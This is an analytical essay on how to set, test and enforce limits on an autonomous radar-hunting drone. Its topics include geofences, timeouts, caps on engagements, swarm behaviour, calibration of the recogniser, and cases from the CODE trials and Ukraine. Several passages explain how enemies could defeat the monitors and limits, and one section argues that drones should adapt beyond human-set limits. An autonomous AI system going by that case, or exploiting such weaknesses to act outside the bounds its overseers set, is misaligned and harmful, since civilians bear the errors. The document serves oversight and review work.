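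The directive assigns an official to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but gives no numbers. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing missions, so someone has to set those levels. Reviewers should get the figures in writing before testing begins, so that the programme cannot later choose a threshold that its results happen to meet.

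### What remains unpredictable within the limits

Suppose the drone passes, its limits hold, and it is allowed up to two engagements in a rectangle containing five radars. If it attacks only radars, it could attack none, any one, or any two in either order, which gives 1 + 5 + 20 = 26 possible sequences, ignoring when each strike happens. If it could also mistake any of 50 other vehicles for a radar, there are 3,026 possible sequences.

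Without the cap, six missiles would allow 326 sequences against the radars alone. The cap removes 300 of them, but the commander still doesn't know which of the remaining 26 will occur.

The uncertainty matters if the commander needs the strikes for a particular purpose. If friendly aircraft will cross the northern half of the rectangle at 11:00, the drone might stay within every limit and still use both engagements on radars in the south. The commander could allow strikes only in the northern half until 10:50, which makes the result more useful but gives the drone less ground to search. Each extra limit of this kind makes the strikes somewhat more predictable but leaves the drone fewer targets.

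The order of strikes can also affect civilians. If the drone destroys one radar, people may run over to help the crew. A second radar 100 m away was an acceptable target five minutes earlier, but a strike on it now could kill the rescuers. The fence, the timeout and the permitted class do not prevent this, and reviewers who considered each possible strike separately would miss it. A minimum distance between strikes would help, since the monitor can calculate that without recognising a rescuer.

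### Learned software

Engineers can train a neural network to recognise radars and then freeze it, so that it no longer changes. A frozen network normally produces the same output when given exactly the same input, and earlier tests still apply to it. But nobody can read its rules as they could read a list of radar frequencies. Two pictures that look alike to a person may produce different results, and the tests cover only a small sample of possible pictures.

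If the network keeps learning during the mission, its earlier test results gradually stop applying. The ICRC thinks a change in how a weapon selects targets calls for a new legal review, and nobody can carry one out while the drone is out of contact. In practice, that rules out in-flight learning that affects target selection. The drone could still record pictures for engineers to use after it returns.

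The ICRC's objection to "blind firing" could also apply to frozen software if nobody can predict or explain its output. The ICRC considers such a weapon indiscriminate by nature, so tight limits on area and time would not solve the problem.

This seems right for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict at all. It is less convincing for a frozen recogniser whose error rates testers have measured in the conditions where the army will use it. Engineers may be unable to explain why it rejected one lorry and accepted another, but they could predict fairly well how often it makes such mistakes. Whether that is enough depends on how much explanation the ICRC requires. A reviewer might reasonably accept less explanation where the test evidence is strong and few civilians are present.

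### Groups of drones

Drones that exchange information can behave in ways that no single drone would. For example, one drone might mistake a milk tanker for a radar and send the tanker's position to nine others, which treat the message as confirmation. All ten could then attack because of a single error, even though each stays within its own cap of one engagement.

Testing such a group is much harder. If each drone is always in one of four modes (searching, approaching, attacking or returning), ten drones have 4^10, or about a million, combinations of modes, without counting differences in weather or terrain. Many combinations will be harmless or impossible, but testers need a way to find out which. The American directive requires testing to include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour (behaviour that arises from the interaction of the parts), but doesn't specify how to do it.

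The ICRC argues that people can predict the performance of a complex swarm only as probabilities that depend on the conditions they expect it to meet. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a system, and concludes that machine-learning weapons of this kind would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

One reply is that commanders already use weapons whose effects they can predict only as probabilities. Gunners don't know where a particular shell will land. If half their shells land within 100 m of the aim point and the errors follow a bell curve, about 94% land within 200 m and 99.8% within 300 m. Artillery is not generally considered indiscriminate by nature because of this spread. The ICRC elsewhere asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty", which is less than complete knowledge.

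The reply works only if the probabilities for a swarm are as well founded as those for artillery. Gunners can measure the scatter of their shells on a range, and the enemy can do little to alter it. A swarm's behaviour depends on what its sensors detect and on the messages its drones exchange, and an enemy can interfere with both. Large errors are also rare with shells, whereas one false message could send all ten drones to the same wrong place. Probabilistic knowledge should be enough where testers have measured the probabilities under conditions close to those of use. It is hard to see how they could do that today for a large, closely interacting swarm.

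In a 2018 white paper that Danzin quotes, the US government argued that automated identification, tracking and selection of targets can make strikes more accurate and less dangerous to civilians. A swarm might well make fewer mistakes on average than the weapon it replaces, but the commander also needs to know how bad the rare mistakes could be, which an average doesn't measure.

Limits can make a group of drones easier to test by making each drone operate separately. Planners could divide the rectangle into ten strips 2 km wide and 10 km long, give one to each drone and stop the drones from sharing target reports. Reviewers could then rely largely on tests of a single drone. However, with a 450 m turning margin along every edge, each drone could fly over only about 10 of its 20 km².

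A shared cap on engagements can fail if jamming also cuts the links between the drones, because they then can't count one another's strikes. A cap of five is safe only if planners divide it before launch, for instance by allowing five of the drones one strike each and sending the other five unarmed to search.

### Evidence to ask for before approval

A reviewer can't repeat all the tests, but can ask the programme for evidence on the points where the limits are most likely to fail:

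- Tests at the boundary. Most flights in the middle of the rectangle reveal nothing about the fence. Testers should place radars just inside and just outside the engagement area and offer targets just before and after the timeout. The drone should also hold fire on some radars inside the line. If it attacks a radar 50 m inside the fence from 5 km away, it may be ignoring the error in its own estimate of the radar's position.
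- Tests with failed sensors, including failures in mid-flight. If eight components matter to the limits, there are eight single failures and 28 possible pairs. Hobbs and colleagues use a method that classifies unsafe commands in four ways: the controller gives a command it shouldn't, omits one it should give, gives it too early or too late, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. A monitor that blocks a strike just after the missile has left is an example of bad timing.
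- Tests against people who are trying to make the limits fail. Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would prevent adversaries from manipulating weapons specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. A test team could put a decoy beside a friendly radar, or move the drone's apparent position slowly enough to look like wind.
- Logs that show why the drone attacked or held fire, with the software version and the limits in force at the time. The Senate committee's draft would require autonomous weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

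Logs are especially hard to recover from a loitering munition, which destroys its own memory when it hits a target. If jamming prevents it from transmitting them first, investigators have no log of the strike. They would recover logs mainly from drones that found no target, and those could make the weapon look more cautious than it is. Designers might add a small recorder that the drone drops before its final dive, but someone would then have to find it in enemy territory.

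### Whether operators can predict the drone

The American directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in what a weapon can do and how to use it with appropriate judgment. The services must also establish training that helps operators and commanders understand the weapon's limitations under realistic conditions, including enemy action. An operator who passes a course may still be unable to predict what the drone will do. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had been trained, but little of their training covered false alarms.

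Reviewers could ask for a direct test of whether operators can predict what the drone will do. Trainers stop a recorded mission at a random point, show the operator the limits and the drone's surroundings, and ask whether the drone will attack, keep searching or leave. They then play the rest of the recording to check the answer. An operator who gets 59 independent cases right in a row has shown, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 5%.

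An operator's score for predicting what the drone will do depends on which cases are tested. If the drone holds fire in 90% of them, an operator who always predicts that it will hold fire scores 90% without understanding its limits. A better test would include equal numbers of attacks and refusals, with many cases near the fence, close to the timeout or after a sensor failure. Operators should also say how sure they are of each prediction, because those who are wrong but certain are probably less likely to ask for help before launch than those who have doubts.

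The commander needs a slightly different test, because the commander chooses the limits. Trainers could present several rectangular areas with different numbers of radars, civilian vehicles and decoys, and ask how many false alarms to expect in each. A commander who gives the same answer for 50 vehicles as for 500 has learned the drone's specifications but not how to apply them to an area.

### Who will do the testing

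All this requires an organisation with enough staff and independence to report bad results. In the United States, the current directive gives much of that job to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and the Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

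*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by GAO, the congressional audit office. Officials told GAO that military AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The surveyed projects included some for target recognition, the function that most needs testing on the radar-hunting drone.

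The Senate draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses should be far more common than unlawful strikes, so they can reveal a problem earlier. For example, if the monitor blocks three attacks on milk tankers in the first 50 missions, reviewers can suspend the approval before the drone hits one.

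## Judging what the limits cost when events change

A monitor that blocks attacks on milk tankers will sometimes also block an attack on a real radar, such as when the radar has moved 1 km outside the permitted area. If that radar then guides a missile into a friendly aircraft, people will have died because of the limit.

### The case for letting the drone adapt

The area limit stays fixed, so a moving target can leave the area before the drone strikes it. A radar vehicle driving at 30 km/h crosses the 10 km width of the rectangle in 20 minutes. If the drone's sensors cover a strip 2 km wide, it needs about 42 minutes to search the whole rectangle once, so a radar could drive across while the drone was searching the other end. The radar may also escape after the drone finds it. Suppose the drone has to fly into its target and starts 5 km behind a radar that is heading straight for the edge.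 The drone catches up in a little over two and a half minutes, but the radar drives 1.3 km in that time, so it escapes if it started closer to the edge than that.

Enemies also learn where the limits are. If an army searches the same rectangle every day, radar crews will notice that no drone ever attacks beyond the eastern edge. A crew whose radar has a range of 40 km can then move it 1 km outside that edge and still cover the whole rectangle. Enemies could also read the limits from a captured drone if its computer stored them unencrypted. Ukrainian experts examined a Russian drone's computer in 2026 and found it unencrypted, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. They could view its stored images of the terrain and the code that showed which targets it was trained to attack.

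Jamming makes this worse because it cuts off the operators who could respond. In January 2021 General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, said that operators might be unable to supervise drone swarms where communications are heavily contested. Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* quotes him doubting that "any human can keep up with a drone swarm". He wanted a discussion of how much human involvement is necessary, but only for non-lethal decisions.

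Together, these points make a strong argument against holding a drone to its limits when events change. A drone out of contact has newer information about the rectangle than anyone else on its side, but the limits bind it to an older judgment by people who can no longer see the place. If it holds fire, somebody may later have to fly past the radar it spared. And if a drone always gives up when something unexpected happens, the enemy can stop an attack by staging a surprise.

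Boulanin and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same problem in 2020. They argued for human supervision partly because autonomous systems cannot adapt to situations their programmers did not foresee, and an intelligent enemy can easily trick them. Recognition software has improved much since then, but enemies can still build decoys. In any case, a drone out of contact has no supervisor, so its planners have to decide beforehand how it should respond to different kinds of surprise.

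### Four kinds of surprise

| Surprise | Fence | Timeout | Permitted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target leaves | Harms, by stopping pursuit | Helps, by ending the search of an area that may now hold only civilian vehicles | Does nothing |
| A new threat appears | Harms if it leaves too little room to evade | Does little | Harms if the threat is of another type |
| Civilians arrive | Helps only if they stop somewhere closed to strikes | Helps, by ending the danger sooner | Helps if the drone recognises their vehicles, but does nothing for people beside a radar |
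| The purpose lapses | Does nothing | Helps, and may be the only protection | Does nothing |

The clearest cost arises when the target leaves, though the ground beyond the fence is also ground that no analyst has checked.

A new threat to the drone itself is a weaker reason to loosen the limits than a threat to people. If a gun vehicle outside the permitted class fires at a crewed aircraft, the crew may shoot back to save their lives. A drone has nobody on board, so letting it shoot back would risk civilians to save a machine. It can dodge or leave instead, if the flight boundary gives it room. The limits do much more harm if an unlisted model of radar starts guiding missiles at a friendly aircraft with people in it, because a hard limit still forbids the drone from attacking the radar.

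A strike can be within every limit and still be wrong if civilians have arrived near the target. Suppose a bus carrying 30 evacuees breaks down 40 m from a radar at 10:35, and the drone finds the radar at 10:40. The radar is inside the engagement area, the timeout is 15 minutes away, the class is correct, and the drone has used none of its permitted engagements. The monitor allows the strike, which would probably kill many of the passengers. A commander who assumes that any strike within limits is acceptable will miss this, because the bus changes nothing that the monitor checks.

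The reason for a strike can disappear even if nothing changes inside the rectangle. Suppose a drone is sent to destroy radars so that two friendly aircraft can cross at 11:00, but at 10:30 bad weather cancels the crossing. The radars are still military objectives, but destroying one that day now gains less. If a strike would probably kill a farmer living nearby, a proportionality judgment that relied on the benefit of protecting the aircraft may no longer hold. A person might also hold fire when the law permits a strike, perhaps because the two sides have just begun exchanging prisoners. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a weapon that fires whenever sensor data match its target profile removes this discretion, unless somebody is supervising it and has time to intervene.

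More capable software would help with some surprises more than others. The drone's sensors could detect an escaping radar or a new threat, and possibly the bus, but no sensor can detect a cancelled flight. The responses also differ, since adapting to an escaping radar means attacking where the drone otherwise couldn't, and adapting to the bus means withholding an attack it would otherwise make.

### What the CODE flights showed

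DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) to develop drones that could adapt without a communications link. DARPA (2016) planned a final phase in which one person would command up to six real aircraft, along with simulated ones, against an "active, unpredictable adversary".

The programme reached roughly that stage at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests with up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. The aircraft stood in for armed ones, and a human commander gave them objectives. When they lost communications and satellite navigation, they shared what information they could, divided up the work and kept searching. They engaged targets the commander had planned for and others that appeared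 during the test, all protected by simulated air defences.

In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigershark drones and up to 14 virtual aircraft flew four runs while the team switched on virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA (2019) reported that the aircraft met their objectives even without communications or GPS. Previously, a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission.

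This is good evidence that a group of drones can replan without an operator, but poor evidence about whether they would attack the right things. The targets and threats were largely virtual, and a drone that finds a virtual radar has not had to tell it from a milk tanker in haze. Neither announcement gives the number of correct and mistaken engagements or mentions any simulated civilians.

The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that the Pentagon meant to equip. The team scaled the virtual threats to match, but computing time doesn't scale. If software takes 10 seconds to make a new plan, an aircraft flying ten times as fast covers ten times the distance in that time.

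DARPA judged the tests itself, working with Raytheon, which supplied the software, and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, which supplied the virtual environment. All three had reasons to want the tests to succeed. The navy's aviation command agreed to take over the software, so at least one customer thought it was worth having.

The announcements don't describe what limits on force the aircraft had, so CODE isn't evidence that tight limits would have made the missions fail. The aircraft could have done much of what they did, such as changing routes and dividing up search areas, inside a fixed engagement area.

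### Drones that finish attacks in Ukraine

An analyst with the 413th drone regiment said in August 2026 that Ukrainian drones increasingly complete their missions after Russian jamming cuts the link (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). In most cases a person has already chosen the target. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes drones that people still fly by hand, with neural networks recognising the object and steering the last stretch. Valle adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military.

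A drone of this kind has a very tight target limit, because it may attack only the object its pilot selected. It is also out of contact only briefly. If it loses its link 1 km from the target while flying at 100 km/h, it strikes 36 seconds later. The invented drone could strike 45 minutes after losing contact. Success with these drones is weak evidence of how a drone that has to find its own targets would perform.

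Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, a company owned by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that the software helps the drone pick out a target, lock on and strike, with or without a pilot, including under jamming.

In 2024 a Ukrainian company apparently tried removing the target limit. Its owner, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, says that ten quadcopters flew to the front line near Bakhmut with no link to anyone and attacked whatever they found in a set area. "Everything it sees will be killed," he told New Scientist. Pilots using other drones later found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* notes that his statements are the only evidence of the trial, and he sells drones. He says his company has not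 repeated it, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

The area was the only limit he mentioned. If his account is right, that limit would not have protected a medic, a wounded soldier or a civilian who had stayed behind. Such a drone still works when the enemy moves, because it attacks anyone it finds.

The rules in force allow less autonomy than that trial used. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the last stages of an interception, UNITED24 Media reports, although the country has no official policy framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people make the key decisions, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026).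 But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. The ministry may not apply its rule to tests, or the rule may already be weakening.

Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones over the city of Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. On 6 July one of them killed three civilians near a petrol station. Ukrainian investigators believe its operators programmed it to fly to the station and choose the final target there itself. It had a camera and a small computer but no antenna for communicating with an operator. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank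 CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

On this account, the drone had a programmed location and a class of objects to attack. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions a timeout or a boundary on where it could strike. A limit on target class restricts what a drone selects, but not where its warhead explodes if it hits something on the way. The people at the petrol station would have been no safer if the drone had adapted better, because flying round the building would have taken it to the propane tanks.

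### Adaptation that people approve first

Planners can recover some of the benefits of adaptation by deciding in advance how the drone may respond to changes. One way is to add a branch, which is a set of alternative limits that people check before launch, plus a condition for switching to them.

For the invented mission, the planner might add a strip 3 km wide beyond the eastern edge. In this strip, the drone may attack only a radar that it first detected inside the rectangle and has tracked continuously since. The strip is wide enough for the drone to catch a radar driving straight out if the chase starts from within about 11 km. It covers 30 km², which the analysts can check in an hour and a half. Strips of that width around all four sides would cover 216 km², more than the rectangle, so it makes sense to add them only where radars are likely to go.

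The condition has to be something a simple monitor can test, such as a time or a position. A condition like "if the enemy appears to be retreating" would leave the judgment to the software. The number of branches also has to stay small, because five conditions that can each be true or false give 32 combinations, and somebody should check them all for contradictions.

CODE used a related approach, which J.C. Ledé of the Air Force Research Laboratory called "play-based tactics". It let people create new tactics fairly easily from one mission to the next. If commanders and lawyers approve each play and the area in which the drone may use it, a play works like a branch. A play that tells the drone to engage threats wherever they appear is closer to a goal.

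An enemy who learns about a branch may try to trigger it, for example by driving a radar across the edge to lead the drone towards decoys. The drone would waste a missile or miss other radars, but it would still attack in a place that people had checked. Branches cannot deal with events that nobody foresaw.

Setting wider limits for flight than for force helps with some of those. For example, the drone might be allowed to fly up to 5 km beyond the rectangle on every side but attack only within the original engagement area. It would then have room to evade a missile. It could also follow an escaping radar for 10 minutes without attacking and report the position when contact returns, so that a person can decide whether to send another weapon. If the report is five minutes old, a radar driving at 30 km/h must be within a circle of about 20 km². If the last sighting is 45 minutes old, the circle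 is 1,590 km². However, the wider flight limits require 600 km² of reserved airspace instead of 200, and they increase the chance that the drone crashes on somebody or falls into enemy hands.

The third remedy takes the idea of an engagement area that the drone can only shrink and applies it to all of the drone's limits. The drone may narrow them during the mission, but only people may widen them. This is looser than the UN draft, which bans a system from changing its own mission parameters, and it would let the drone rule out strikes on the ground around the broken-down bus.

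Narrowing the limits can also make the mission fail. If the drone wrongly detects 40 convoys and rules out a circle of 500 m radius around each, it loses up to 31 km², about a quarter of the 132 km² where it may attack. An enemy could also park an old bus beside every radar to prevent strikes. A failed mission is usually a better error than dead passengers, but a commander who depends on the strikes needs to allow for it.

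Planners must also decide whether the drone may lift limits it has added itself. If it stopped attacking because of haze, it could reasonably start again once the air cleared, since people had approved strikes in clear air. If it closed an area because of a bus, it would have to rely on the same recogniser that detected the bus to tell whether the bus had gone. The bus might only be hidden behind a barn. Closures to protect civilians should therefore last until a person lifts them or the mission ends.

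### How sure the drone would have to be

A critic could accept all these remedies and still argue for an exception that lets a drone attack a radar 1 km beyond every approved area if its identification of the radar is nearly certain.

Suppose a correct strike gains 1 unit and a wrong one costs 20. Holding fire counts as zero, so the gain from a correct strike already includes whatever harm the surviving radar would have done. If the drone is right with probability p, attacking pays on average only when:

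p − 20(1 − p) > 0

Solving this gives p > 20/21, or about 95.2%. If a wrong strike does 5 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 83%, and if it does 100 times as much, the threshold is 99%. Choosing the ratio means weighing a destroyed radar against civilian deaths, so a person has to choose it before launch.

The threshold is higher if somebody can try again later. If a second drone, sent after a fresh check, would recover 70% of the gain, attacking immediately adds only 0.3 units, and the threshold rises to 98.5%.

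The same arithmetic applies inside the limits. In the rectangle with 50 other vehicles, about 90% of the drone's alarms were right, which is below the 95.2% that a cost ratio of 20 requires. Planners shouldn't let the drone attack there either until its recogniser mistakes fewer than about one vehicle in 210 for a radar, instead of one in 100. Testers can measure that rate before launch and analysts can count the vehicles in the rectangle, but nobody has done either for a place where the drone wasn't expected to go.

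The sum also assumes that the drone's stated confidence is accurate. If the drone attacks whenever it reports 97% and is right 97% of the time, each strike gains 0.37 units on average. If it is right only 90% of the time, each strike loses 1.1 units on average. The display would show 97% in both cases, so nobody watching it could tell that the rule was doing harm.

### Why confidence fails in unfamiliar places

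Many recognisers work out their confidence by comparing the categories they know. The network gives each category a score, and the software turns the scores z into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in category i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z) over all the categories)

Suppose the network is trained to recognise only radars, lorries and buses, and the drone's camera picks up a combine harvester with a raised unloading arm. If the scores are 6 for radar, 2 for lorry and 1 for bus, the software reports 97.6% confidence that it has found a radar. Because the software has no "something else" category, that figure shows only that the harvester resembles a radar more than it resembles a lorry or a bus.

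Engineers can add such a category, or a separate check that rejects pictures unlike those in training. They can also calibrate the recogniser by adjusting its percentages until they match how often it is right in tests. These measures help, but calibration holds only for conditions similar to the tests. The exception to the drone's limits would apply mainly in situations that its planners had not foreseen. Tests are least likely to cover those situations, so the confidence figure would be least reliable there.

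The confidence figure can also depend on an assumed ratio of radars to other vehicles. If that ratio is set at one to ten, as in the rectangle with 50 other vehicles, the software will still report 90% confidence in a valley with one radar and 200 other vehicles, where only 32% of its alarms are correct.

An enemy can make this worse by choosing which surprises the drone meets. A good decoy should produce a high confidence score, so requiring a higher score before the drone attacks won't necessarily keep it from hitting a decoy.

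Armies can make more places familiar to their drones by collecting data there. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that analysts warn Russia's recent daytime attacks with jet-powered drones serve to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. More data should improve recognition, but a new camouflage net or an unusual farm vehicle can still be unfamiliar, even in a place the drones have photographed many times.

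### Human crews also make mistakes

A fair comparison is between the drone and real crews, who make mistakes. The crew of the Patriot battery in 2003 shot down a friendly aircraft, and the crew over Kunduz in 2015 attacked a hospital. If tests showed that a drone made half as many mistakes as crews on the same kind of mission, holding it to tighter limits than theirs could lead to more civilian deaths.

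A person who confirms each target may also add less protection than the rules assume. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the drone should set its own limits, since people who draw a fence the day before are at least under less time pressure than an operator with five seconds to press a button.

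The crews' mistakes also support caution about attacks made out of contact. Both crews were short of working communications equipment and missed information that other people had. A drone without a link cannot receive such information either, and it cannot refer anything that looks odd to a person.

Drones that run the same software can also make the same mistake at the same time. If 100 crews each have a 2% chance of attacking the wrong vehicle, and their mistakes are independent, about two will do so. A software fault that affects 2% of missions might also produce about two mistakes among 100 drones on an average day. But if the fault causes drones to misidentify one model of milk tanker, and many of those tankers are on the roads one morning, most of the drones could make the same mistake before anyone finds out.

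The objection does show that planners should take evidence of good performance seriously. If a drone has done better than crews in farmland as well as desert, commanders and reviewers can approve a larger area before the next mission. But that evidence does not support letting a drone widen the limits by itself in a place where nobody has compared it with a crew.

### How limits widen over time

People may widen the limits too readily. Suppose a unit extends both the outer rectangle and the timeout by 10% every week because radars keep escaping. Each change looks minor, but after ten weeks the rectangle has grown from 200 km² to 519 km² and the timeout from 45 minutes to 117. This gives the drone nearly seven times as many square-kilometre-hours in which to make a mistake.

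The feedback commanders get encourages them to loosen the limits. They hear about a radar that drove out of the permitted area and later shot at a friendly aircraft, but not about a tractor outside the area that the drone would otherwise have attacked. A run of successes can also mislead them. After 30 missions without a wrong strike, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% per mission (at 95% confidence), and those missions were flown under the old limits, so they don't show how often the drone would strike wrongly under looser ones.

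The war in Ukraine creates this pressure on a large scale. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely push aside human decisions about proportionate force and avoiding civilians. Meduza reports that until recently armies used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. According to Kryzhanivska, some Russian designs could find, select and attack targets without an operator by 2 December 2026, when Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones. This change in what the weapons can do doesn't prove that any particular unit relaxed its rules.

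Some limits are easy to relax because they exist only as policy. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission alone. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, they wait for an operator's decision before attacking. An army under heavy jamming might drop that requirement without rebuilding the drone. It would then be using an autonomous weapon that reviewers may have approved only as a semi-autonomous one.

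Several rules would slow the gradual expansion of these limits. Each mission should start from the originally approved limits, so that last week's extension does not become the default. Anyone who proposes a change should compare it with those limits and say what new evidence supports it. An officer who isn't responsible for the next mission's success should approve the change. In an emergency the commander may need to extend the limits before getting approval, in which case the extension should expire when the mission ends.

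Units can also collect the missing evidence by having the drone photograph the object whenever a limit blocks a strike, so that people can identify it later. Suppose they examine 40 blocked strikes and find 36 radars and 4 civilian vehicles. If a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good, attacking all 40 would have done more harm than good (80 against 36, counting each correct strike as 1). To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 21 (the break-even rate) of the blocked strikes would have been wrong, the unit would need 62 independent cases with no civilian object among them. Even then, the result would apply only to places and conditions like those in the photographs.
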